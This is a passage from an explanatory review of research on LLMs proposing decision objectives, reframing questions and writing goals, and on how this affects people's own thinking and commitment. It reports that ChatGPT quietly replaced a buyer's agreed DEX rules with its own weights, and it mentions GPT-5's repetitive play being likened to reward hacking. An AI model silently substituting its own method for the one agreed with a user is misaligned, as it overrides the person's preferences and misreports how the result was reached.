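Simon and Siebert tried two ways of improving the lists for cybersecurity and drug development. The first was chain-of-thought prompting, which guides a model through intermediate steps. They expanded the detailed prompt with nine of Keeney's devices for finding objectives, such as making a wish list for an ideal alternative. The second was to criticize the model's list and ask for a revision. They could tell the model that two objectives were not separable, for example, but not how to restate them.

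In the table, the first number in each pair is for cybersecurity and the second for drug development.

| Property | Detailed prompt | With step-by-step guidance | With expert criticism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 2.5, 4 | 4.5, 4 | 4.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| Complete | 3, 5 | 4, 4.5 | 3.5, 4.5 | 4, 4.5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 3 | 5, 5 |
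| Concise | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 3.5, 3 | 4.5, 5 |

Together, the two techniques cut each list to six objectives, largely by removing means objectives. Completeness rose by one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drug development. So the techniques mainly fixed faults that a trained person could also fix by trimming the list, and did much less to supply missing objectives.

The criticism has to come from someone who knows value-focused thinking, so the student could not easily use this technique herself. Simon and Siebert wrote the criticisms and scored the revised lists themselves, and they tried only two cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

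### The four-step procedure

Based on these results, Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure that leaves people the tasks GPT-4o Mini did badly:

1. People write their own objectives, and only then does an AI system write a list from a detailed prompt.
2. People merge the two lists. If an objective appears on only one of them, they keep it if it is essential and not redundant.
3. The AI system rewords the objectives to make them clearer and easier to measure. People then group similar ones and combine any that they cannot judge separately.
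4. People check that the final set reflects the decision, and go back to an earlier step if it does not.

Simon and Siebert demonstrate the procedure on the defence department's energy decisions. They wrote nine objectives to stand in for the human list, and the AI system produced 12. The researchers kept the six objectives that were on both lists and three others. The AI system reworded these nine, and the researchers then cut them to six.

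Creating domestic energy jobs and avoiding political friction were both on the human list but were dropped during the merging. "Minimize energy consumption" became a goal of using less energy without reducing mission capability, and then just "Maximize mission capability". Simon and Siebert explain that other objectives already cover the effects of using energy. But if the department's leaders had cared about jobs or political friction for their own sake, an analyst could have removed one of their fundamental objectives while simplifying the list. The people who own a decision therefore need to see what each step deletes, as well as the final set of objectives.

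The demonstration shows how the procedure works but does not test it, because the human list and the final check were hypothetical. Simon and Siebert also note that, for a defence department's leaders, reducing the vulnerability of supplies, one of the six remaining objectives, may be only a means to mission capability and safety.

### How far the scores apply today

Simon and Siebert scored only sets of objectives written by AI, so their scores do not show how sets written by people would do on the same scale. A fair comparison would have raters score both kinds without knowing which was which. Simon and Siebert cite two comparisons from education with results more favourable to AI. In one, experienced teachers saw no significant difference in quality between the goals that experts and ChatGPT wrote for special education pupils. In the other, AI-written learning objectives were about as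 good as those of human instructors, although they had weaknesses such as being hard to achieve. Both tasks are more standardized than deciding what a company or a ministry wants.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o Mini. Simon and Siebert ran some of their prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and got broadly similar results, although Gemini wrote shorter lists. They also found much the same pattern with three benchmark papers from other journals. But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with models from 2026. A related paper from March 2026, *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs*, proposes a framework for judging what LLMs and people contribute to a decision and includes two benchmark cases.

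Simon and Siebert wrote in INFORMS's announcement of the study that AI "cannot yet distinguish what truly matters". This fairly describes the lists they scored, but it may no longer hold for organizational decisions, where a stronger model could get better at spotting means objectives. For personal decisions, a stronger model will not be enough by itself, because it would still have to learn from the student which objectives are only means for her.

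### LLMs across a whole decision method

Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested larger models, ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3, on a personal decision. They played someone choosing an electric car for up to €35,000 in Slovenia and took both chatbots through the eight stages of DEX, a method for comparing options on many criteria. DEX grades each criterion on a short ordered scale, such as "low", "medium" and "high". It uses tables of rules instead of weights to specify, for example, how good the purchase cost is for each combination of price and registration fee.

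The researchers, who have used DEX for decades, were most impressed by the first stage, in which the chatbots proposed criteria. They knew of no earlier method that could produce such a detailed list in about a minute, and thought using chatbots this way could save days or even weeks of work. When ChatGPT arranged its criteria in a tree, they judged the tree comparable to the work of the best university students.

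This assessment is much more favorable than Simon and Siebert's, but the two studies used different standards. Bohanec and colleagues judged the output by eye and did not score it for redundancy or completeness. The lists they print contain some of the faults that Simon and Siebert found. DeepSeek's list includes both battery size and range, even though it gives range as the reason battery size matters. ChatGPT's tree includes both peak charging power and charging time, and a buyer wants more power mainly to spend less time charging. Larger models therefore still produced overlapping criteria when nobody asked them to avoid overlap.

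The chatbots were also good at finding cars on the market and collecting data on them, though some of the data was out of date. They were less reliable at applying the method. ChatGPT's explanation of how it had evaluated the cars showed that it had replaced the agreed rules with weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.4 for capability and 0.2 for responsibility, which covered safety, technology and sustainability. In another session it calculated a weighted score as 3.15 when the correct total was 3.2.

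The change to the weights was more serious than the arithmetic error because it altered how much each of the buyer's objectives counted. Bohanec and colleagues warn that the preferences an LLM suggests are generalizations from its training material and may differ substantially from the user's. They recommend using LLMs to propose criteria and collect data, then moving the decision model to specialized software, where the user sets the rules and the software does the calculations.

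Other researchers have tried LLMs for particular steps of an analysis. In *Large Language Models as Data Sources* (2025), researchers chose quality-of-life indicators as criteria and had GPT-4 score climate policies on them. They then used a standard formula to turn the scores into a ranking that roughly matched one from an informed assessment. The researchers consider GPT-4's scores a credible starting point for deliberation. This is evidence that an LLM can help judge options against objectives, but not that it can choose the objectives.

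*LAMDA* describes a way of using LLMs to turn ordinary text into an influence diagram, a map of the decisions, uncertainties and values in a problem. Its developers applied it to disease control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic. Because the method starts from what people have said they care about, it should reflect their concerns better than a list of objectives written from a one-line description. But it cannot be relied on to supply an objective that nobody in the discussion raised, and people still have to review the diagram.

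### Goals that models choose for themselves

The objectives a model lists for someone else's decision may not show what it would pursue given a free choice. Two studies have compared the goals people choose with those LLMs choose.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to imagine passing the time in a room full of everyday items and to invent at least three tasks. GPT-4o did the same, either with the instructions alone or with the instructions and a participant's questionnaire results on personal values and thinking style.

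When another person was in the room, 58% of the tasks people invented involved more than one player, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's tasks without a profile and 24% with one. Relaxing and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks, but 3% of GPT-4o's without a profile and 5% with one. Even with a profile, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic, such as writing or making music.

The profiles therefore did little to make GPT-4o choose as people do. They described broad values such as openness to change, so a student who tells an LLM only that she values independence may get objectives that reflect the model's tendencies more than her own values. Describing what she liked and disliked about her last job might work better, but Lu and colleagues did not test profiles that specific.

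GPT-4o's tasks differed from people's, but a separate group of 75 people, who did not know which tasks came from GPT-4o, rated its tasks as more novel and more fun. The raters saw everything the participants had written but only the first task GPT-4o produced for each profile, which could affect the comparison if first ideas differ from later ones.

The second study, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), followed choices over a longer period. In it, 175 people played a game with six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Each player had 144 turns to choose a potion and guess its recipe, with feedback after each guess, and then took a surprise test on all six. Five models each played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, was trained specifically to imitate people in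 psychology experiments.

| Player | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the test | Chose the same potion as last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept making it. Its median test score was about 17%, which is what a player who knows one of the six recipes gets. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a system exploits a known way to get positive feedback. But the instructions only described a game about creating potions, and GPT-5 created them successfully more often than people did. People seem to have added a goal of their own, learning the recipes, although nobody paid them for it.

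When Molinaro and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reason step by step, its test score rose only to 32%. Telling it to act like the university students in the original experiment had almost no effect. On a website that matched the one people had used, GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potion and recipe even when the recipe was wrong. But Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, so not all LLMs choose this narrowly.

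Resembling people is not always an advantage. In a second game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time, and people tended to stick with their choice even after a better one appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B had a similar bias, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs. A player trying to fill as many nets as possible would do better without this bias.

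Neither study had a model help someone with their own decision, so both are only indirect evidence about proposed objectives. But they give the student a reason to state goals that seem too obvious to mention. If she wants to learn from the summer as well as get through it successfully, an LLM may leave learning out of the objectives it proposes.

### The missing master-list study

None of this research measures how well an AI-written list helps people recognize objectives they have left out. Nobody appears to have published a version of Bond and colleagues' 2008 experiment with an AI-written master list.

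Such a study could begin as theirs did, with people who face a real choice of internship and have a week to write down their own objectives. The researchers would then randomly assign each person one of three lists of objectives, all the same length. Experts would write the first list. An LLM would write the second from a one-sentence description of the decision, and the third after asking the person some questions. Each list would also include a few objectives that hardly anyone should want, to identify people who ticked items without thinking.

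After ticking and rating the objectives on their own list, everyone would see any objectives from the expert list and the general AI list that they had not yet seen. The ones they ticked would show what their first list had missed. Before counting the ticks, analysts who did not know where the objectives came from would merge near-duplicates and separate means objectives from fundamental ones. Otherwise, people could tick the same concern several times, making a repetitive AI list seem more helpful than it was.

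An LLM's list could replace an expert one if the AI lists helped people recognize about as many important objectives as the expert list did, and people then ticked few of the extra objectives. If people ticked many important extras, the AI lists would have left gaps that people had not noticed by themselves. If the list based on questions did better than the general one, that would suggest that an LLM's lists fall short partly because it has little information about the person.

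## What a restated question or a ready-made list does to a person's own thinking

Even a list of good objectives can do harm if reading it keeps a person from thinking of others that matter to them. How likely this is depends partly on why people leave objectives out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, suggest two reasons. People may think too narrowly, for example by considering the short run but not the long run. They may also think too shallowly, stopping before they have listed every objective within the concerns they did consider. Suggestions from someone else could help a person who thinks too narrowly, but a person who stopped too soon may only need a reason to carry on.

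### Narrow and shallow thinking

Bond and colleagues began by having 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, tick the relevant ones on a list of 36, and explain why they had missed some. Of the 78 students who gave usable answers, about 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% thinking too little. But people often don't know why something failed to come to mind, so some of these explanations may be guesses.

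Bond and colleagues then went back to their 2008 experiments and sorted each master list into four categories. For internships, these were tangible benefits, professional skills, later job offers and psychological benefits. In the first experiment, students had written an average of 2.60 objectives in the category where they did best and 0.58 in the one where they did worst. The researchers calculated that these averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if the students had remembered the same share of objectives in every category. They concluded that the students had thought too narrowly.

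But chance alone could produce a gap like this. Suppose a student ticks 14 objectives, in categories of four, four, three and three, and had thought of six of them at random. Some categories will contain more of the six than others by luck, and ranking the categories afterwards makes that luck look like a pattern. On average, her best category will contain about 2.5 of the six and her worst about 0.6, almost the same as the real students' results. The reanalysis is therefore very weak evidence of narrow thinking. It does show that students missed objectives even in their best category, as they would if they had stopped too soon.

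### Headings and examples

Bond and colleagues next tested ways to help people list their objectives. In their first experiment, 20 doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic wrote an average of 7.25 objectives unaided. They then saw five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added an average of 4.5 more. About 2.9 of the objectives they later ticked on a master list matched only these additions and nothing on their first list. The improvement may have come from the headings or from trying a second time.

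In the second experiment, students starting an MBA programme had one try at listing their objectives for choosing a school. Some got a blank page, some got five headings, and others got a page with four examples printed at the top: school reputation, core marketing quality, school ranking and faculty reputation. Everyone then ticked relevant objectives on a master list of 28. The table gives the averages for the 158 students who completed every step correctly.

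| | Blank page | Headings | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives listed | 9.2 | 12.7 | 12.2, including the examples |
| Objectives listed, adjusted for the examples | 9.2 | 12.7 | 10.45 |
| Relevant objectives missed | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

The adjustment is necessary because the examples gave some students a head start. Students with a blank page wrote, on average, 2.24 of the four examples themselves, so Bond and colleagues subtracted the other 1.76 from the total for students who saw them. The adjusted total, 10.45, was not significantly higher than 9.2. Students who saw examples also missed about three more relevant objectives than the others. Headings led students to write more objectives, but they missed just as many as students with a blank page, so their lists were more specific but not more complete.

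Bond and colleagues relate the result for examples to part-list cueing, a memory effect in which seeing some items from a list makes it harder to recall the rest. For instance, someone who has memorized a 20-item shopping list will often recall fewer of the other 15 items if shown five than if shown none. This is surprising because related hints usually help memory. In 1984 the psychologist Raymond Nickerson called the effect "a persisting enigma" in the title of a paper. Thinking of objectives differs somewhat from recalling a list, since people may work out some of their objectives on the spot.

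The evidence that examples hinder people is also less certain than the table suggests. Bond and colleagues do not say whether students matched the four printed examples to the master list along with their own entries. If students matched only their own entries, the examples would count as missed, and that could account for up to 2.2 of the 2.9 extra misses. Three of the four examples were about reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done better. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a few examples help, but weaker reason to think they do harm.

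### Warnings and targets

The third experiment used the internship homework that Keeney describes, completed by 295 MBA students. The students first listed their objectives, averaging 6.4 each. Bond and colleagues then randomly gave each student one of six requests. One was only to review the list and add anything missing. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can think of more without much extra effort.

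| Request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning alone increased the average fivefold, although it did not mention any possible objectives. Many students had evidently stopped while they still had more to say. Adding headings to the warning made no statistically significant difference, which also suggests that shallow thinking was the larger problem. The students rated the objectives they added about as important as the ones on their first lists.

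Still, some of the student entries counted in the table may have repeated earlier ones. In the dissertation experiment, 4.5 additions produced 2.9 new matches on the master list. At the same rate, the 4.87 additions from students with a target of nine would produce about three new matches. These students were also doing coursework and may have tried harder to meet the target than someone working alone would.

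Even after this help, students found many more relevant objectives on the master list. A long list therefore seems to help when people see it afterwards, but a few examples shown at the start do not seem to. People see the master list after they have finished searching their memories, so it cannot interfere with the search. When they see four examples first, they still have most of their objectives to recall, and the examples may keep them thinking about similar concerns.

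A list of objectives from an LLM can be as long as a master list and still have the drawbacks of examples shown early. If the student with two internship offers asks for objectives before she has written any, she may get 20 plausible ones and recognize many as her own, but she could then find it harder to think of any that the list lacks. This is a prediction from the results on examples, since none of these experiments tested a long but incomplete list shown first. The fault-tree experiments are consistent with this prediction, because people who saw a shortened list of causes did not allow enough for the missing ones.

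### Restated questions

An LLM can also direct a person's thinking by rewording their question. Rewording can be very useful to people who have trouble describing what is wrong. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 messages in which 27 people aged 60 to 87 asked for help with their phones and tablets. Some messages buried the problem in detail, and many left out which device or app the person was using.

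The researchers gave 48 of these messages to GPT-4o, which asked up to three follow-up questions about each. The researchers answered from the conversations in which the person had originally got help, or with "I do not know". GPT-4o then restated the problem as a question for a search engine. Google searches found a correct solution for 35.4% of the problems with the original wording and 68.8% with GPT-4o's version. A smaller model, OS-Atlas, restated only about one problem in eight correctly, and its versions did no better than the originals.

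The results do not show how much of the improvement came from the wording, because GPT-4o also had the answers to its follow-up questions. Knowing which app has frozen, for example, may help more than any rephrasing. Sharifi and colleagues also showed pairs of original and restated questions to 48 younger adults, who said they understood 94% of the restated questions and 66% of the originals. But they saw only restatements that experts had judged correct, and they always read the original first, which could have made the restatement easier to follow.

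GPT-4o's other restatements were less reliable. Experts judged 25% of them partly correct, meaning that they left out something essential or added an invented detail, and 6% incorrect. The older adults did not check any of them. Sharifi and colleagues thought the difficulties behind the original wording would also keep people from judging the new wording accurately. Although someone who knows about tablets can test whether a fix works, only the student can say whether a restated question about her summer is still the one she wanted to ask.

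A restatement can be clear and still change the request. Sharifi and colleagues had GPT-4o invent more messages in the same style and restate them. In one, a person complains that Facebook is not working as it did before and asks how to make it normal. GPT-4o restated this as a question about how to go back to the previous version or settings. The person may only want the app to work, and would be just as happy with a repair or a short explanation of the new layout. Searching for the old version makes them less likely to find either.

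### How LLMs and people give hints

LLMs seem to reframe problems more readily than people do. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small LLM play a student working through problems step by step. A helper read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. The researchers compared 25 people with four LLMs as helpers on 30 brain teasers.

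| | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which they interrupted | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of interruption | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Hints that mainly reframed the problem | 15.3% | 24.8% |
| Hints that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Hints that came close to revealing it | 29.7% | 45.1% |

Because the LLMs also interrupted more often, they reframed about 23% of all the problems, while people reframed 11%. The human figure comes from only about 17 hints, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference was similar, though, when helpers could read all of the student's reasoning before deciding whether to interrupt. In that version, 23.0% of the LLMs' hints and 16.0% of people's hints reframed the problem.

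Reframing is often the right way to help with a brain teaser, since the wording may be meant to mislead. The LLMs differed from people in how much they added to the reframing. When Teo and colleagues sorted the same hints by how much of the answer each gave away, 5.4% of people's hints offered only a general reframing, compared with 0.9% of the LLMs' hints. The LLMs also interrupted on 72% of the teasers that the student would have solved without help, while people interrupted on 37%.

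In a larger test that added mathematics and faulty computer code, 25.5% of the LLMs' interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Seeing the help did not make the simulated student reliably better at similar new problems. That result may not apply to people, because a simulated student cannot get bored or discouraged, or practise over several weeks. The comparison of hints is more useful here because real people wrote one side of it. It suggests that an LLM tends to reword the student's question before she has had much time to think about it.

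### Thinking before or after seeing AI suggestions

Experiments that vary when people get AI help can test more directly how that help affects their own thinking, but researchers have more often studied LLMs that produce all the ideas. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies of using LLMs to come up with ideas. The LLM produced all the ideas in 46 of them, and only four used it mainly to stimulate people's own ideas.

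Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who began alone finished with an average of 5.6 ideas, compared with 3.9 for those who had GPT-4 from the start. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063), so the claim in the abstract that early use reduced the number of original ideas is too strong.

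People who began with GPT-4 also wrote ideas that overlapped more with its suggestions, scoring 0.90 on a measure of shared wording, compared with 0.65 for the others. Some of this gap is inevitable, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen yet. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. The others' confidence in their own creativity hardly changed during the task, but those who began with GPT-4 became less confident. One of them wrote that it was "difficult to think of something more creative than AI".

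The benefit of thinking before using AI may appear only on later tasks. *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) compared people who worked without AI, people who used ChatGPT as they liked, and people who had to think of their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve them. Having to think first did not make people more creative on the first task. On a second task, without ChatGPT, the people who had thought first did better than both other groups. Those who had used ChatGPT freely, most often by just telling it to produce the solution, did about as well as those who had never had it.

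*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the experiment whose task comes closest to making a decision. Each of the 393 participants received a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and was asked to write an essay defending a decision on a civic issue. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use an LLM for the first third of that time, the last third, throughout, or not at all.

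When people had 10 minutes, those who had the LLM from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra time helped them a great deal but did little for those who had the LLM from the start. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they probably would not have noticed which arrangement suited them.

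These experiments support the order that Keeney, Simon and Siebert recommend, in which people write their own list first, at least when there is time. The student has a week, so she can begin alone. Someone who has to answer a job offer by the end of a phone call may do better to ask an LLM at once. But none of the experiments asked people for their objectives. Supporting a claim or weighing documents depends mostly on facts and arguments, and an LLM may be able to supply more of these than the person can. It has less information about what the person wants, so starting with its ideas could be riskier for objectives than for the tasks researchers have tested.

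### Questions that make people reflect

An AI system can also ask people what they want before it produces anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. In their study, 297 people in the United States each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work for a client.

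For the first brief, about half the participants saw two panels between their request and the AI's draft. One panel had questions about the message, the reader, the result they wanted, their main objective and the depth of the brief. The other broke the task into parts, with choices of approach, structure and issues to consider. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

| | With panels for first brief | Without panels |
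|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for second brief, out of 39 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |
| Mental load during first brief, out of 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The panels improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and people who had used them did 0.07 points better on the second. These gains are small, and an AI model scored the briefs. Human raters, who read 107 of the briefs, found larger gains of about 0.4 points on each brief. But they saw the original formatting, and people who used the panels had included more headings. The results for memory are less certain, because only 159 people returned for the test and it asked them only to name their topics.

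People who used the panels wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it. That could be a problem for any assistant that asks about goals, since people may turn the questions off. For the second brief, 40% of all participants made little effort to specify the task themselves and pasted in a large part of the instructions as their prompt, even though the best briefs could win a bonus.

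The AI also filled the panels with options based on each person's request, so the benefit could have come from its suggestions as well as from the person's own reflection. Kewenig and colleagues did not test the two panels separately or compare them with a fixed set of questions. They also did not check whether the writers would have chosen the objectives in the finished briefs by themselves. The result is good evidence that stopping to specify a goal improves the work, but it does not show that an AI system can ask about goals without influencing them.

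Kewenig and colleagues also describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which an AI system asked designers questions. These designers thought more about the underlying problem and came up with more practical solutions than designers without AI. They also felt more confident and spent more time generating and revising ideas than people who reviewed the AI's output.

Questions may work less well once people get used to them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that people who see the same prompts repeatedly can learn to answer them without thinking, and may start to reflect only when a system tells them to. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but Kewenig and colleagues' results do not count against it, because the longest gap in their study was three days.

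One alternative is to give people feedback afterwards. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people worked on problems with an AI assistant and, after some of them, saw a summary of what they had asked for and which parts they had worked through themselves. A bar showed how the work had been split, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The paper reports that this kind of feedback reduced how much thinking people handed over. A similar bar could show the student how many of her objectives she had written before the LLM proposed any.

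### The order in which to use each kind of help

Bond and colleagues recommend that people who have written a list alone try to roughly double it before looking at anyone else's. The table adds the newer evidence to their advice.

| When | Help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | A blank page and some time | Moderate: beginning alone led to better essays when people had enough time, and to more creative work later, but nobody has tested it with AI-proposed objectives |
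| Second | A warning that the list is probably half complete, with a target | Good: a randomized experiment on a real type of decision, though it counted entries and did not judge the final choice |
| Third | Headings or open questions | Mixed: headings added little to a warning, and questions about goals improved written work |
| Last | A full list to tick | Good for recognizing objectives, but the experiments used lists written by people |
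| Not at the start | A few examples | They did not help, and may have hindered people |

An LLM could give most of this help without proposing any objectives. Once the student has written six, it could tell her that most people miss about half and ask for six more. If she gets stuck, it could ask what she would want from the summer apart from work. It would show her its own list only when she had nothing left to add. This takes longer than asking the LLM for 20 objectives at once, and people who want a quick answer may not want to do it.

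If the LLM cannot tell what she is asking, it has to clear that up at the start, preferably by asking her. Otherwise, it is safer to restate the question after she has written her objectives, because she can then check whether the new wording leaves any of them out.

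## Whether people act on goals that an AI wrote

The student can carry out her choice of internship with one email. Other goals, such as asking a manager for feedback every Friday, take weeks or months of effort, and a person can agree with such a goal and then do little about it. Researchers have begun to test whether people pursue a goal less when an AI system wrote it. Much of this work concerns psychological ownership, the feeling that something, such as a goal, is one's own. The management scholar Jon Pierce and his colleagues theorized that people come to feel ownership of a thing by controlling it, putting something of themselves into it and knowing it well. Someone who writes a goal does all three.

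### An experiment with New Year goals

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) describe the most direct test so far in *Optimized but Unowned*. Early in 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made any New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and what had felt frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a short explanation of what makes a goal well formed and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals of the same length from each person's reflection. Participants in this group had to retype the goals word for word, and software checked their typing so that they couldn't make changes.

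The explanation used the SMART checklist, which managers have used since the 1980s. A SMART goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Learn more about the field" would score badly, while "By 31 August, ask five people at the firm what they do all day, and note which of their jobs I would want" would score well. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated every goal from 1 to 5 on each item. The goals people wrote averaged 3.70 and the AI's averaged 4.69. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap.

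Chi and colleagues report such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Goal quality differed by 0.99 points with a spread of about 0.44, so d was 2.26. This is very large, partly because the AI's goals all scored nearly alike, which made the spread small. Ownership differed by 2.03 points on a scale from 1 to 7 with a spread of about 1.47, so d was 1.38. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person from the group with the higher average would feel more ownership than a randomly chosen person from the other group about five times out of six.

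| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Own goals | AI-written goals | Size of gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 (not significant) |

People found the AI's goals easier than their own, but they were less confident of achieving them. The researchers had expected people to be at least as confident with the AI's goals, since a clear goal usually looks more achievable.

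Two weeks later, 332 people returned, in similar proportions from both groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The gap is smaller when measured by the average share of goals acted on, which was 65% (1.95 of three) for people who wrote their own and 48% (1.43 of three) for those with AI-written goals. People who wrote their own goals also remembered them better, although the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

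People who received AI-written goals did not come to feel that the goals were more their own. Their average ownership was 4.23 at the follow-up, almost the same as at the start, while ownership among people who had written their own goals fell from 6.22 to 5.84.

The figures for action come from a yes-or-no question about whether the person had taken at least one concrete step, so someone who made a single phone call counts the same as someone who trained every day. People may also have judged themselves more strictly against the AI's more specific goals. For example, a walk to the shops can count as a step towards "getting fitter" but may not count towards a goal of three gym sessions a week.

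### What the experiment does not separate

Because Chi and colleagues assigned people at random, the experiment is strong evidence that receiving three finished goals, with no chance to change them, makes people less likely to say that they acted on them. But the groups differed in more than who wrote the goals. People who wrote their own could use everything they knew about their lives, whereas GPT-5.2 had only a short reflection about the previous year. GPT-5.2 also had to write three clearly different goals, while a person writing alone could devote all three to the one thing that mattered most.

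People may therefore not have wanted some of the goals that the AI wrote. The importance ratings fit this explanation, because they came from a question about whether the goal reflected what the person truly wanted. If so, part of the gap exists because the AI knew too little about the person, and an assistant that knew more could narrow it. Chi and colleagues raise this possibility.

It is also hard to tell how the retyping affected the results. It meant both groups typed a similar amount, and Chi and colleagues think that, if anything, it narrowed the gap in ownership. But copying someone else's text without being able to change a word could just as well have annoyed people and widened the gap. Few real assistants make people retype text like this.

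### Does ownership explain the difference?

To find out why people were less committed to the AI's goals, Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied two numbers: how much AI authorship lowered ownership, and how much commitment rose with each extra point of ownership among people in the same group. The product was about 1.3 points of the 1.5-point gap in commitment. Across the five other ratings in the table, ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the effect. A figure above 100% means that people with AI-written goals would have scored slightly higher than the others if they had felt the same ownership. Scores on the SMART checklist did not explain the gaps in ownership, commitment, importance or confidence.

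However, ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action. This estimate is very uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from just above zero to about twice the estimate.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. People were randomly assigned to receive the AI's goals, but how much ownership they felt was not randomized. Someone who was already planning to take up running would feel that a goal about running was theirs and would also be more likely to run, even if the feeling itself made no difference. Chi and colleagues point out that they measured ownership two weeks before they asked about action. Acting on a goal therefore cannot have created the feeling of ownership, but an earlier plan could still have caused both. The other ratings have no such gap in time, and some of the questions overlap. A person who feels "a strong sense of personal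 connection" to a goal will almost certainly agree that it reflects what they want.

A better test of ownership would keep the goals the same and vary only whether people could change them. Researchers could give everyone three AI-written goals and let half the participants reword or replace any of the goals. They could then compare participants who chose to leave their goals unchanged with similar participants who weren't given the choice, though identifying similar participants would be difficult.

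The results also differed with people's confidence in their general abilities (trait self-efficacy), which Chi and colleagues measured at the start. By reducing people's sense of ownership, AI authorship lowered commitment by about 1.57 points among people with low confidence and about 1.01 points among people with high confidence. Chi and colleagues find this troubling because they expect, based on earlier research, that unsure people are the most likely to ask an AI for goals, though they did not observe who seeks help. Confidence made only a modest difference, explaining 1.5% of the variation in ownership, and the result concerns how people felt about their goals rather than what they did. It is a reason to ask unsure people questions before offering them finished goals, but it does not show that they would do better with no help.

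### Help with a goal the person has chosen

Before LLMs were widely available, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm that suggested goals. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, a study of 259 people, they found that it harmed both the quality of people's goals and their motivation to pursue them. GPT-5.2 clearly solved the quality problem, at least by the standards of the SMART checklist.

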